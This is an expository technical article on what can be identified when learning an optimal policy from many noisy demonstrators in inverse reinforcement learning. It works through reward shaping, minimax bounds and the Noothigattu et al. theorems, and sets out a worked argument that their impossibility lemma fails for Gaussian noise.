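# Learning an Optimal Policy from Many Imperfect Demonstrators: What Can and Cannot Be Identified

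## Demonstrations, rewards and what it means to recover a policy

Learning from demonstrations means working out how to perform a task by watching others do it. Engineers use it when good performance is hard to define. Driving is the usual example, because drivers trade speed against comfort and safety without ever stating how much each matters to them. Most methods assume that the demonstrators perform the task well. Real people slip, misjudge consequences and want slightly different things, so a learner that copies them also copies their faults. Watching many people instead of one might help, because faults that differ from person to person could cancel out. How far they cancel depends on the number of demonstrators and on how much information the learner has about the way they err.

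### A small decision problem

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Its value is the expected discounted total reward of following it, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

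For example, suppose a reader is either at home or in the library. In each period she can stay where she is or ride her bicycle to the other place, and the ride always succeeds. She receives a reward of 2 in every period that begins in the library, each ride reduces her reward by 1, and γ is 1/2. If she starts at home, rides over and then stays, she receives −1 in the first period and 2 in each later period, for a discounted total of −1 + 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1. Staying at home forever gives her 0 and riding back and forth gives her −2/3, so riding over and staying is optimal.

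The reward in this example is linear in two features of each state and action, whether the period begins in the library (weight 2) and whether she rides (weight −1). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) uses the same form, with a weight vector *w* and a feature vector for every state and action. The feature expectations μ of a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Riding over and staying has μ = (1, 1), because the discounted periods in the library add up to 1 and there is one undiscounted ride. Riding back and forth has μ = (2/3, 2). The value of a policy is the dot product *w*·μ, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for the first policy and 4/3 − 2 = −2/3 for the second.

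So two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward. This guarantee is useful when the expert is good, but matching mediocre demonstrators produces a mediocre policy. To do better, a learner has to find out something about the goal behind the demonstrators' behaviour.

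### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner infers that goal, in the form of a reward function, from the observed behaviour. It knows everything else about the MDP. The main difficulty, which the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls degeneracy, is that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions.

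Many different rewards can explain the reader's behaviour. Suppose the learner knows that she acts optimally and has watched her long enough to be certain that she rides from home to the library and stays there. A reward of zero everywhere explains what she does, because every policy is then optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the constant reward as a pathological case of this kind. Her true rewards multiplied by ten also explain her behaviour, since rescaling by a positive number does not change how policies rank.

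Reward shaping also preserves the order of policies, though less obviously. It adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for passing from state *s* to state *s*′, where the potential function Φ can assign any number to each state. In the discounted sum along any path, the next step subtracts what the previous step added for arriving in a state. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, so the total changes by the same amount for all policies. With Φ = 0 at home and Φ = 4 in the library, her rewards change as follows.

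| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Ride to the library | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in the library | 2 | 0 |
| Ride home | 1 | −3 |

Someone with the original rewards enjoys the library and puts up with the ride, while someone with the shaped rewards enjoys the ride there, gets nothing out of the library itself, and hates riding home. The three policies above still have values of 1, 0 and −2/3 starting from home, and both people behave identically. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proves that positive rescaling and shaping preserve optimal policies, and that any other transformation may change which policies are optimal unless one assumes more about the MDP.

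Here the learner knows more about the MDP, which makes the ambiguity even larger, because a candidate reward only has to fit this one environment. Let *h* and *h*′ be the rewards of staying at home and riding from home, and *l* and *l*′ the rewards of staying in the library and riding from it. Her policy is optimal exactly when *h*′ + *l* ≥ 2*h* and 3*l* ≥ 2*l*′ + *h*′. Any four numbers that satisfy both inequalities fully explain her behaviour, and the feasible reward set is the set of all such rewards.

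Outside knowledge can shrink this set. If the learner assumes that the reward is linear in the two features, the shaped table is ruled out, because no pair of weights produces it. But the weights (2, 1/2) remain possible alongside the true (2, −1), so the learner still can't tell whether she dislikes cycling or rather likes it. For noisily rational demonstrators, who make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward, econometricians remove the shaping freedom by fixing the payoff of one action in each state beforehand. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out this method in full.

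### Identifiability and the three targets

Let a world specify everything the learner does not know, namely the true reward and, if the demonstrators are imperfect, how they err. Each world produces a probability distribution over the data. A quantity is identifiable if any two worlds that produce the same distribution also agree on that quantity. Identifiability is therefore a property of the map from worlds to data distributions, and changing the learning algorithm cannot alter it. Kang notes that no estimator based on the data alone can distinguish two rewards that give the data the same distribution.

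Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this definition to compare kinds of data. They treat a data source as a function from reward functions to data, so a learner cannot distinguish two rewards that yield the same data. The data suffice for an application, such as computing an optimal policy, exactly when any two rewards that yield the same data also yield the same result in that application. Anything a learner computes from its data is therefore at least as ambiguous as the data. If each of two data sources distinguishes a pair of rewards that the other cannot, the two together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone.

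Recovering what the demonstrator knows can mean recovering the reward, the optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, or the optimal policy in a changed environment. The demonstrator's behaviour determines only the second of these.

The reward itself cannot be identified, as the table shows, but part of that failure is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates representational from experimental unidentifiability. The representational part is harmless because it concerns reward functions that lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers rewards that depend only on the state and are added to a known reward, which fixes their scale. It shows that only a constant shift in such a reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment.

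A learner can get an optimal policy for the original environment by copying a perfect demonstrator, since her policy is optimal under every reward in the feasible set. It doesn't need to determine which reward is correct. It does less well if it picks some reward from the set and optimises that, because it might pick the constant reward, under which any behaviour is optimal. Skalse and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. She would then take every action if the reward were constant, so the learner could tell from her behaviour whether it was, and all the rewards that remain in the set have exactly the same optimal policies. Copying also works only in states the demonstrator visits. If the reader had started in the library, she would never have left it, and the learner would not know what she does at home.

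Most of the other data sources that Skalse and colleagues examine also determine the optimal policy in a fixed environment. One exception is a noiseless ranking of outcomes, because a learner who knows only how three outcomes rank can't work out whether the middle one is better than a coin toss between the other two.

Suppose the environment changes: ice covers the road, and a ride from home now reaches the library only one time in four. When a ride fails, the reader ends the period at home and still incurs the penalty for riding. Under her true reward she should now stay at home, which has value 0, since riding until she gets through has value −0.8. A learner that had settled on the shaped table would have her keep trying, because the table gives a reward of 1 for every attempt. A learner that had settled on the weights (2, 1/2) would do the same. Shaping done properly for the new environment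 would give a positive reward for arriving and a reward of −1 for a failed attempt. But the demonstrations contain no information about what a failed ride is worth, because no ride failed in the old environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version for rewards that may depend on the next state. Some rewards that fit the first environment perfectly have entirely arbitrary expected values wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Cao and colleagues argue that the reward is worth recovering because it is needed to predict what people would do in a different environment, whereas a policy is enough to imitate them in their current one.

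All of this assumes that the demonstrator behaves as the learner supposes. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal, and when they are not, copying them no longer achieves even the second target.

### Two worlds with the same data

We can prove that nobody can recover the optimal policy from a given kind of data by finding two worlds that produce the same data distribution but have different optimal policies. Noothigattu and colleagues prove their limit on learning from a crowd this way. The smallest such pair of worlds involves only one decision.

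Travellers choose between a north road and a south road, one of which gives a reward 1 higher than the other. The learner sees that 60 per cent go north. This could happen if north is better and 40 per cent of travellers make a mistake, or if south is better and 60 per cent make a mistake, perhaps because an old sign points the wrong way. Both cases produce the same split, so the learner cannot identify the better road, however many travellers it observes.

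A short argument bounds the resulting loss. Let *L*₁(π) and *L*₂(π) be the suboptimality gaps of a policy π in the two worlds, that is, the value of the optimal policy minus the value of π. Suppose that *L*₁(π) + *L*₂(π) ≥ *D* for every policy π. A learner turns data into a policy, possibly with some randomness. Because the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so does the learner's output, and its two expected losses add up to at least *D*. Any learner therefore has an expected loss of at least *D*/2 in at least one of the two worlds. This is a minimax bound, which limits the best worst-case loss that any method can achieve.

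In the roads example, a learner that goes north with probability *q* loses 1 − *q* in the first world and *q* in the second. These losses always sum to 1, so *D* = 1, and the learner can achieve the bound of 1/2 by flipping a fair coin. The bound isn't always achievable. If north is better by 3 in the first world and south is better by 1 in the second, the smallest possible sum of losses is still 1, so the bound is still 1/2. But the lowest loss a learner can guarantee is 3/4, by going north with probability 3/4.

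Proofs of this kind work only if no policy is optimal in both worlds. In a finite MDP, this condition guarantees that *D* is above zero. Different sets of optimal policies are not enough, because if the sets overlap, the learner can choose a shared policy and lose nothing. This is why the constant reward did no harm to a learner that copied the reader. The bound is also only on the loss in the worse of the two worlds. A learner with good reason to think misleading signs are rare would go north and usually be right, but it could not get that reason from the travellers' choices.

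### What more demonstrators do

More demonstrators reduce sampling error, which is a different problem. With 100 independent travellers, the learner can estimate the share that goes north with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The standard error falls to about half a point with 10,000 travellers and about a twentieth of a point with a million. Cao and colleagues make the same distinction for sequential tasks. The learner can estimate a policy by counting observed actions, and the observed frequencies converge to the true ones as long as every state keeps recurring. Inferring the reward from the policy is the inverse problem, and it remains ambiguous even when the policy is known exactly.

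Both worlds predict 60 per cent, so the learner cannot tell them apart any better with a million travellers than with a thousand. Data from some tens of thousands of travellers would have been enough if the predictions had been 60 and 59 per cent. If the learner knows that fewer than half of the travellers make a mistake, it can rule out the second world and infer the better road from the majority's choice. With 100 travellers, the majority is then wrong about 2 times in 100, and the chance of error falls towards zero as the number of travellers grows.

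Demonstrators can be imperfect in several ways, and each calls for a different fact of this sort:

- Each demonstrator may act perfectly on a slightly distorted version of a common goal.
- Demonstrators may have the right goal and the right plan but slip at random, some of them more often than others.
- They may be noisily rational, so that the probability of a mistake falls as its cost rises.
- They may fall short of the optimum by no more than a known amount, or in an order that the learner knows.
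- They may share a systematic bias, such as a mistaken belief about what an action leads to, that the learner does not know about.
- People who rate behaviour instead of producing it may disagree with one another, through carelessness or because they want different things.

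## Teachers who each pursue a noisy version of one goal

IRL methods typically assume a single optimal demonstrator, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). Noothigattu and colleagues instead assume many teachers whose goals are noisy versions of one true weight vector *w*. Teacher *i* has the weights *w*ᵢ = *w* + ηᵢ, where the noise vectors ηᵢ are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each teacher acts optimally for her own weights, so she errs only because her weights differ slightly from *w*. The learner sees one trajectory of *L* steps from each teacher and wants a policy that does well under *w*.

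The case for a shared goal comes from an analogy by the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but depart from it when they are distracted or forget how a sentence began. Rawls thought that people likewise share moral rules and follow them imperfectly. Whether people actually err in this way is a separate, empirical question.

Suppose many readers face the earlier choice between home and library, with true weights of 2 for the library and −1 for riding. Each reader's two weights equal the true ones plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 1. About 70.5 per cent of readers ride to the library and stay there, which is the right plan. Another 24 per cent stay at home because they dislike the ride too much or like the library too little, and 5.5 per cent enjoy cycling enough to ride back and forth forever. Under the true weights, these plans are worth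 1, 0 and −2/3, so the average value across readers is about 0.67.

### Matching the average teacher

The uniform mixture is the policy that picks one teacher at random and follows her policy throughout, so its value is the average of the teachers' values. A learner can't follow this policy directly, because one trajectory doesn't show what a teacher would do in states she never reached. But the learner can add up the discounted features along each trajectory, average these totals over the teachers, and look for a policy whose feature expectations match the average. Theorem 3.2 of Noothigattu and colleagues gives conditions under which the value of such a policy is within ε of the mixture's value, with probability at least 1 − δ.

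The theorem assumes that every feature lies between −1 and 1 and that *w* has a length of at most 1, which fixes the units. The proof then allows an error of ε/3 for each of three things that can go wrong:

- The policy may match the observed average only approximately. If the two vectors are at most ε/3 apart, the values differ by at most ε/3, because *w* has a length of at most 1.
- A teacher may have been lucky or unlucky in where she started and where her actions took her. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation, keeps this error below ε/3 if there are enough teachers.
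- The trajectories stop after *L* steps. With *d* features, the missing part is worth at most γ^*L* × √*d*/(1 − γ), which shrinks quickly as *L* grows.

The resulting requirements are

*n* ≥ 72 *d* ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) teachers and *L* ≥ log(3√*d* / ((1 − γ)ε)) / log(1/γ) steps.

With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.05, this comes to about 1.06 million teachers and 50 steps each. Values in this setting can range from −31.6 to 31.6, so an error of 0.5 is less than 1 per cent of the range. Halving the error quadruples the number of teachers. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 multiplies it by 100. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the number may be large, but note that an earlier system for ethical dilemmas used data from 1.3 million people.

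The constant 72 is also larger than necessary. The proof includes the spread of a teacher's expected total as well as that of her observed total, even though the expected total is fixed once her policy is. Leaving out the spread of the expected total reduces the constant to 18 and the requirement to about 266,000 teachers.

The large number is needed to average out randomness in the environment, not disagreement among teachers. The proof holds the teachers' weights fixed and assumes nothing about them, so they need not resemble *w*, and one teacher observed a million times would satisfy the same bound. In the readers' case, every ride succeeds and everyone starts at home, so each trajectory gives its reader's feature expectations exactly, apart from the steps cut off at the end. With the same four numbers, Abbeel and Ng's bound for a single expert requires about 48,000 trajectories, but their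 conditions on the weights and features are stricter and allow a narrower range of values.

Two well-known algorithms find a matching policy. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the reward weights under which the demonstrations outscore every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give a margin above a chosen tolerance. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within that tolerance of the demonstrations. With many teachers, a mixture is usually necessary because no single deterministic policy reproduces the average of people who act differently.

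The other algorithm comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Many distributions over paths can match the observed average features, and the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference among paths beyond what matching those features requires. When each action has only one possible outcome, this makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its reward. The algorithm adjusts the reward weights to make the observed paths as likely as possible, and stops when the model's expected features equal the observed ones. When outcomes are uncertain, the original method is only approximate. Noothigattu and colleagues credit a later version, based on causal entropy, with removing this limitation.

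Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to the pooled trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and learned a single set of road preferences for all of them. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared about 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that weighted roads only by expected travel time. These scores measure how well a model predicts what drivers do, so if the drivers habitually took bad routes, a model that learned the habit would score higher.

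### How much the average teacher loses

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights can't lead to a terrible plan (Theorem 4.1). They point out that, without this result, it wouldn't be obvious that the average teacher is any good.

Let μ be the feature expectations of the truly optimal policy and μᵢ those of teacher *i*'s policy. Since *w* = *w*ᵢ − ηᵢ, the value she loses under the true weights is

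*w*·(μ − μᵢ) = *w*ᵢ·(μ − μᵢ) + ηᵢ·(μᵢ − μ).

Her policy is optimal for her own weights *w*ᵢ, so the first term on the right is never positive and her loss is at most ηᵢ·(μᵢ − μ). She can prefer a worse plan only to the extent that her noise raises its score relative to the better plan's. Each feature's discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ) in size, so each component of μᵢ − μ is at most 2/(1 − γ) in size, and the vector's length is at most 2√*d*/(1 − γ). If each weight has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise vector's average length is at most σ√*d*. Multiplying the two lengths gives an expected loss of at most 2*d*σ/(1 − γ).

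Noothigattu and colleagues summarise the Gaussian case as a gap of order *d*σ, omitting the factor 1/(1 − γ). This is valid if γ is a constant, but the full bound is 20*d*σ when γ = 0.9 and 200*d*σ when γ = 0.99. Part of this growth is a matter of scale, since the discounted total of any steady reward grows by the same factor.

The general theorem also assumes that very large errors are exponentially rare, and its bound has two extra terms that depend on how rare they are. Neither the assumption nor the extra terms are necessary. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the bound 2*d*σ/(1 − γ) holds for any noise whose root-mean-square size is σ per feature. The noise doesn't need to average to zero. If all teachers overvalue a feature by the same amount, that shared error counts towards σ.

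The bound is loose. When *w* has length at most 1, no policy can lose more than 2√*d*/(1 − γ), so the theorem improves on this limit only if σ is below 1/√*d*, or about 0.32 with 10 features. For the readers, the bound is 8, while the average reader loses 0.33 and the worst of the three plans loses 1.67.

Adding more teachers does not reduce this loss. The number of teachers does not appear in the bound, and with a billion readers the average would still be 0.67, since 29.5 per cent of them would still have the wrong plan. Noothigattu and colleagues call this a persistent gap and say it is expected, because a mixture of suboptimal policies must itself be suboptimal. A learner that copied the readers' most common plan instead of averaging would achieve the full value of 1, but it is harder to say whether any method can beat the mixture in general.

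### Checking the worst case

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that no proof could replace *d*σ with something that grows more slowly, and they give an example in which the loss is of this order. Their argument fails as written when there are many features, but a small change repairs it.

The example has a single state, so a policy just repeats one action. Only the first feature matters, and its true weight is 1. One good action has a value of *d*σ/2 on that feature and 0 on the others. The remaining actions are worthless. They have 0 on the first feature and either 0 or 1 on each of the others, with one action for every combination. A teacher's noise gives her positive weights on some of the irrelevant features and negative weights on others. Because every combination is present, one action always has exactly the features she overvalues. According to the argument, about half of her errors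 are positive and roughly σ in size, so she values this action at about *d*σ/2, and with constant probability she prefers it to the good one.

However, a positive Gaussian error averages about 0.8σ, so *d*/2 such errors add up to about 0.4*d*σ, which is less than *d*σ/2. With few features, the sum often reaches *d*σ/2 by chance, but it varies less relative to its size as *d* grows. If σ is 2/*d*, the largest value the example permits, about a quarter of teachers choose wrongly with 10 features and about 4 per cent with 100. With 1,000 features the share is below one in a million, so teachers lose almost nothing on average.

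Giving the good action *d*σ/4 of the first feature fixes the problem, because 0.4*d*σ is well above *d*σ/4. At the same noise level, over 99 per cent of teachers now choose a worthless action when there are 100 features, and the average loss is close to *d*σ/(4(1 − γ)). The upper bound is eight times as large, so its dependence on *d*, σ and γ is right and only the constant factor could be improved. Even with unlimited teachers, the mixture would get almost none of the available value. The environment is very contrived, though, because with 100 features the example needs more than 10²⁹ actions.

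### Two gridworlds

Noothigattu and colleagues expected the mixture to do much better in practice than in the worst case, and tested this in two simulated environments. Both use a 10 by 10 grid, a discount factor of 0.95, and moves that go in the intended direction 95 per cent of the time. In Sailing, a boat moves around the grid. Each square has ten random features, and the true weights are also random. In Grab a Milk, the agent crosses a room to reach a bottle of milk. There are 16 babies on the way, and the agent should pass the five who are crying to soothe them and avoid disturbing the rest. The true weights are 1 for a feature that penalises each step and rewards reaching the milk, 0.5 for passing a crying baby and −0.5 for passing a quiet one.

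In every run, the learner applied apprenticeship learning to 50 trajectories of 30 steps each, from teachers with Gaussian noise in their weights. The learner's reward was almost identical to that of the uniform mixture in both environments. For an error of 0.5 in an environment like Sailing, Theorem 3.2 requires more than four million teachers and 116 steps, so its requirements are far higher than necessary here.

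The noise mattered a great deal more. These are the rewards of the uniform mixture, averaged over 50 runs:

| Noise σ | Sailing | Grab a Milk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.27 | 3.93 |
| 1.0 | 9.84 | 0.39 |

Doubling the noise reduced the average teacher's reward by about a third in Sailing and nine-tenths in Grab a Milk. The weights in Grab a Milk help explain the larger drop. At σ = 1, about 31 per cent of teachers have the wrong sign on the weight for crying babies, and the same share have the wrong sign on the weight for quiet babies. About 16 per cent have the wrong sign on the first feature, so they gain reward from each extra step instead of from reaching the milk. At σ = 0.5, the shares are 16 per cent for each of the baby weights and 2 per cent for the first feature.

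Noothigattu and colleagues report that the mixture's reward falls roughly linearly for noise levels σ up to 1, consistent with the theorem, but far less steeply than the bound allows. In Sailing, the bound on the loss is 200 at σ = 0.5 and 400 at σ = 1, while the reward fell by only 4.4 between those two levels. The decline levels off at around σ = 10, where the noise overwhelms the true weights. At that level, the average teacher in Sailing does about as well as a boat that moves at random. In Grab a Milk, the average teacher still does clearly better than random movement, which Noothigattu and colleagues attribute to the structure of the task.

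## The claim that no algorithm can beat the average teacher

An algorithm that matches the average teacher has the same loss as that teacher, and adding more teachers does not reduce it. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that in the worst case no algorithm can do better, even with infinitely many teachers and infinitely long trajectories. But an algorithm can do better when the noise is Gaussian, as it is in all their experiments. Their proof has a gap that choosing a different example cannot close. The claim does hold for some kinds of noise, and for learners that do not know how their teachers err.

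Let P(*w*) be the distribution of policies that teachers follow when the true weights are *w*. With unlimited data, a learner would know P(*w*) exactly. Both results are about noise that follows some continuous distribution, independently for each teacher and each feature:

- **Lemma 4.2.** For every such noise distribution, there is an MDP with two weight vectors that have different optimal policies but the same P(*w*).
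- **Theorem 4.3.** For every such noise distribution, there is an MDP in which any algorithm that turns P(*w*) into a policy does no better than the uniform mixture for at least one true weight vector. The mixture itself falls short of the optimum there.

In both statements, the noise distribution comes first and does not depend on the true weights. The results are therefore supposed to hold even for a learner that knows the noise distribution exactly. The AAAI conference version by Noothigattu and colleagues has the same two results and proof sketch, and leaves the full proofs to the longer version.

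### A best dish that only a third of teachers choose

Like the earlier worst-case example, the proof uses an MDP with a single state. Suppose a canteen serves three dishes, each scored on taste and nutrition. Dish A scores 0.5 on both. Dish B scores 1 on taste and −δ/2 on nutrition, and dish C scores −δ/2 on taste and 1 on nutrition, where δ > 0. The true goal gives both features the same positive weight *v*₀. Dish A is worth *v*₀ per meal and the other two are worth *v*₀(1 − δ/2), so A is the best.

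Each teacher adds her own noise to the two weights and orders whichever option scores highest under the noisy weights. Comparing the scores shows that she orders A exactly when both of her weights are positive and neither is more than 1 + δ times the other. She orders B if she cares too much about taste and C if she cares too much about nutrition.

Noothigattu and colleagues choose the two constants so that all three dishes are equally popular. They first set *v*₀ so that half of the teachers have two positive weights. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, this gives *v*₀ ≈ 0.545. Then they adjust δ. When δ is close to zero, almost nobody orders A, because that requires nearly equal weights. As δ grows, A's share rises continuously towards one half, so it must equal one third at some δ, which is about 2.27 for this noise. Dishes B and C are symmetric, so they also get a third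 each.

So A is worth 0.545 per meal and the others about −0.07, yet only a third of teachers order A. A is a moderate dish, so noise in the weights changes its score less, with a standard deviation of 0.71 compared with 1.51 for B and C. Many teachers whose weights happen to be extreme therefore order B or C.

Equal shares alone do not prove that the best dish is unidentifiable. A learner given the features and the noise distribution can correct for the customers that moderate dishes lose in this way. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves describe the two-feature problem as identifiable. To prove the lemma, they need another goal that produces the same shares but a different best dish.

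### One set of orders and three possible goals

They get this by adding features. With four features, the two new ones give the dishes the same scores as before but in different roles, so that B is now the moderate dish. With six features, C gets its turn too. Here is the full menu for Gaussian noise, with invented names for the features:

| Dish | Taste | Nutrition | Cheapness | Speed | Size | Warmth |
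|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.14 | 1 | 1 | −1.14 |
| B | 1 | −1.14 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.14 | 1 |
| C | −1.14 | 1 | 1 | −1.14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the true goal puts a weight of 0.545 on taste and nutrition and zero on everything else, A is best. If only cheapness and speed matter, B is best, and if only size and warmth matter, C is best. The lemma requires only the first four features and the first two goals. According to the proof, the first goal "completely discards" the extra features, so the calculation with two features still applies and each dish gets a third of the orders. The same reasoning gives equal thirds for the other goals.

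Theorem 4.3 would then follow from a minimax argument. The learner sees equal thirds whatever the goal is, so its probabilities of ordering A, B and C can't depend on the goal. It must order at least one dish with probability at most 1/3. If that dish is the best one, the learner earns at most 1/3 × 0.545 − 2/3 × 0.07, or about 0.13 per meal, which is what the average teacher earns. This step is correct, provided all three goals produce equal thirds.

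### Noise on features that do not matter

Teachers act on the true weights plus noise, and the model adds noise to every feature, including the extra ones whose true weights are zero. A teacher in the first world therefore puts some positive or negative weight on cheapness and speed, which changes what she orders.

With four features and standard Gaussian noise, the percentages of teachers who order each dish are:

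| What truly matters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and nutrition | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Cheapness and speed | 25 | 40 | 35 |

A learner with enough data can easily tell these two worlds apart. The instance for the lemma therefore fails, at least for this noise.

The six-feature instance fails for a more general reason. Its six columns contain the same three numbers in each of their six possible orders. Since the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every feature, the noise in the dishes' scores is exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the dishes leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, uses a classical result by the econometrician Charles Manski, which later authors extended to exchangeable noise. Under mild conditions on the noise, people choose one option more often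 than another exactly when its underlying utility is higher. The most popular dish on this menu is therefore the best one, whatever the values of *v*₀ and δ.

The exact shares are not hard to compute for Gaussian noise. The noise in each dish's score has a variance of about 5.08, and any two dishes have a covariance of about −2.41. Only differences between scores affect the order. So equally correlated noise leads to the same choices as independent noise whose variance is the original variance minus the covariance, as Cotton (2026) notes in *Scalable Inversion of Contests with Correlated Performances, Including Softmax and Multinomial Probit*. Here that variance is 7.49, which means a standard deviation of 2.74. The best dish has an advantage of 0.62 over the others, or about 0.226 standard deviations. Its share is the probability that a normal variable with this advantage exceeds two others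 without it:

∫ φ(*x* − 0.226) Φ(*x*)² d*x* ≈ 0.40,

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The other two dishes get 30 per cent each.

So a learner can beat the average teacher in this instance by ordering the most popular dish. With 1,000 teachers, the most popular dish is the best one more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and ordering it earns 0.545 per meal. The average teacher earns about 0.17, slightly more than the proof implies, because 40 per cent of teachers choose well rather than a third.

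A brief search found no erratum or published discussion of this gap. The objection therefore rests only on the calculation, which readers can check against the menu above.

### Why a different example would not help

A failed example does not refute a lemma, because another example might work. With known Gaussian noise, however, no example works in any finite MDP with linear rewards.

Let *m*(*w*) be the feature expectations of a policy that is optimal for the weights *w*. Imagine the same teacher, with the same noise η, in two worlds whose true weights are *w*ₐ and *w*_b. Her own weights are *u* = *w*ₐ + η in the first world and *v* = *w*_b + η in the second. Rearranging terms gives

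(*m*(*u*) − *m*(*v*))·(*u* − *v*) = [*u*·*m*(*u*) − *u*·*m*(*v*)] + [*v*·*m*(*v*) − *v*·*m*(*u*)].

The first bracket is how much she would lose in the first world, measured by her weights there, if she switched to the plan she follows in the second world. It can't be negative, because *m*(*u*) is the best she can do for *u*. The second bracket is the same with the worlds reversed, so it can't be negative either.

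The noise cancels out of *u* − *v*, which equals *w*ₐ − *w*_b for every teacher. The average of the left-hand side over all teachers is therefore the dot product of *w*ₐ − *w*_b with the difference between the average feature expectations in the two worlds. If both worlds have the same distribution of policies, as the lemma requires, then their average feature expectations are equal and the dot product is zero.

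A quantity that is never negative and averages zero must be zero for almost everyone, so almost every teacher would lose nothing by switching to her plan from the other world. With continuous noise, plans with different feature expectations tie with probability zero, so almost every teacher acts the same way in both worlds, apart from differences that affect no feature. In the six-feature canteen, the average for the first two goals is about 0.12 per meal, so those two goals cannot lead to the same orders.

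The last step uses the teachers whose noise is very small. Suppose each world has a unique optimal policy. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the best one beats the second best by some margin, and small enough noise can't change which is best. A teacher with noise this small follows the truly optimal policy in both worlds. She also acts the same way in both, so the two optimal policies must be the same. The argument works whenever the noise has positive density around zero, because some teachers then have noise this small.

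This contradicts Lemma 4.2 for Gaussian noise and most other distributions used in practice. Ties between optimal policies don't resolve the contradiction in any useful way, because the same reasoning shows that at least one of the tied policies is optimal in both worlds, and a learner could choose it and lose nothing. There are only finitely many possible sets of tied policies, so this extends to any number of worlds with the same data. A learner that knows P(*w*) and the noise distribution can therefore always reach the optimum, so Theorem 4.3 fails for the same noise distributions.

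### What the learner has to know

The argument makes few assumptions about the noise. The noise doesn't have to be symmetric or average to zero, and the noise in one feature may depend on the noise in another. Teachers could even greatly overvalue taste on average, as long as the learner knows about this bias and some teachers still have weights close to the true ones.

The learner does not need to know the overall scale of the noise, either, though it does need to know the shape of the noise distribution, including how noisy each feature is relative to the others. Suppose the noise is σ times a random vector, and the learner knows the vector's distribution but not σ. Dividing a teacher's weights by σ doesn't change which policy is best for her, so her behaviour depends only on *w*/σ and the random vector. The learner can identify the best policy for *w*/σ, which is also the best policy for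 *w*.

The proof uses only the teachers' average feature expectations, not the full distribution of their policies. Apprenticeship learning and maximum entropy IRL already estimate these averages from the teachers' trajectories, and the averages contain enough information to identify an optimal policy. The two algorithms fall short of an optimal policy because they reproduce the averages. A better learner would infer which true weights could have produced them, given the noise.

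The learner needs more teachers when their choices are noisier. If the noise in the canteen were ten times as large, the best dish would get 34 per cent of orders and the others 33 per cent each. The learner would need about 65,000 teachers for that lead of one percentage point to reach three standard errors. The best dish is identifiable in both cases, so a learner with unlimited teachers would find it, but the average teacher in the noisier canteen would still lose about two-thirds of the difference in value between the best dish and the others.

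Economists have used the same mathematics for decades to study discrete choice, where a person picks one of several options. In their models, she chooses the option with the highest sum of a fixed utility and a random error. Under standard assumptions about the errors, her expected utility from the best option is a convex function of the fixed utilities, and its partial derivatives are the choice probabilities. *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) calls this the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem. In the teachers' case, the corresponding function is the value that the average teacher expects by her own weights, and its gradient is the vector of average feature expectations. Along any straight line, the component of a convex function's gradient in the direction of movement never decreases, which is the inequality above in another form.

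Economists also do the reverse calculation, inferring utilities from choices. *A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model* (2023) credits this inversion in dynamic models to Hotz and Miller (1993) and Arcidiacono and Miller (2011). *A General Method for Demand Inversion* (2018) turns the inversion into a convex optimisation problem, given the distribution of the errors. Cotton reports inverting the shares of a million options on a laptop in just over a minute when the errors are independent.

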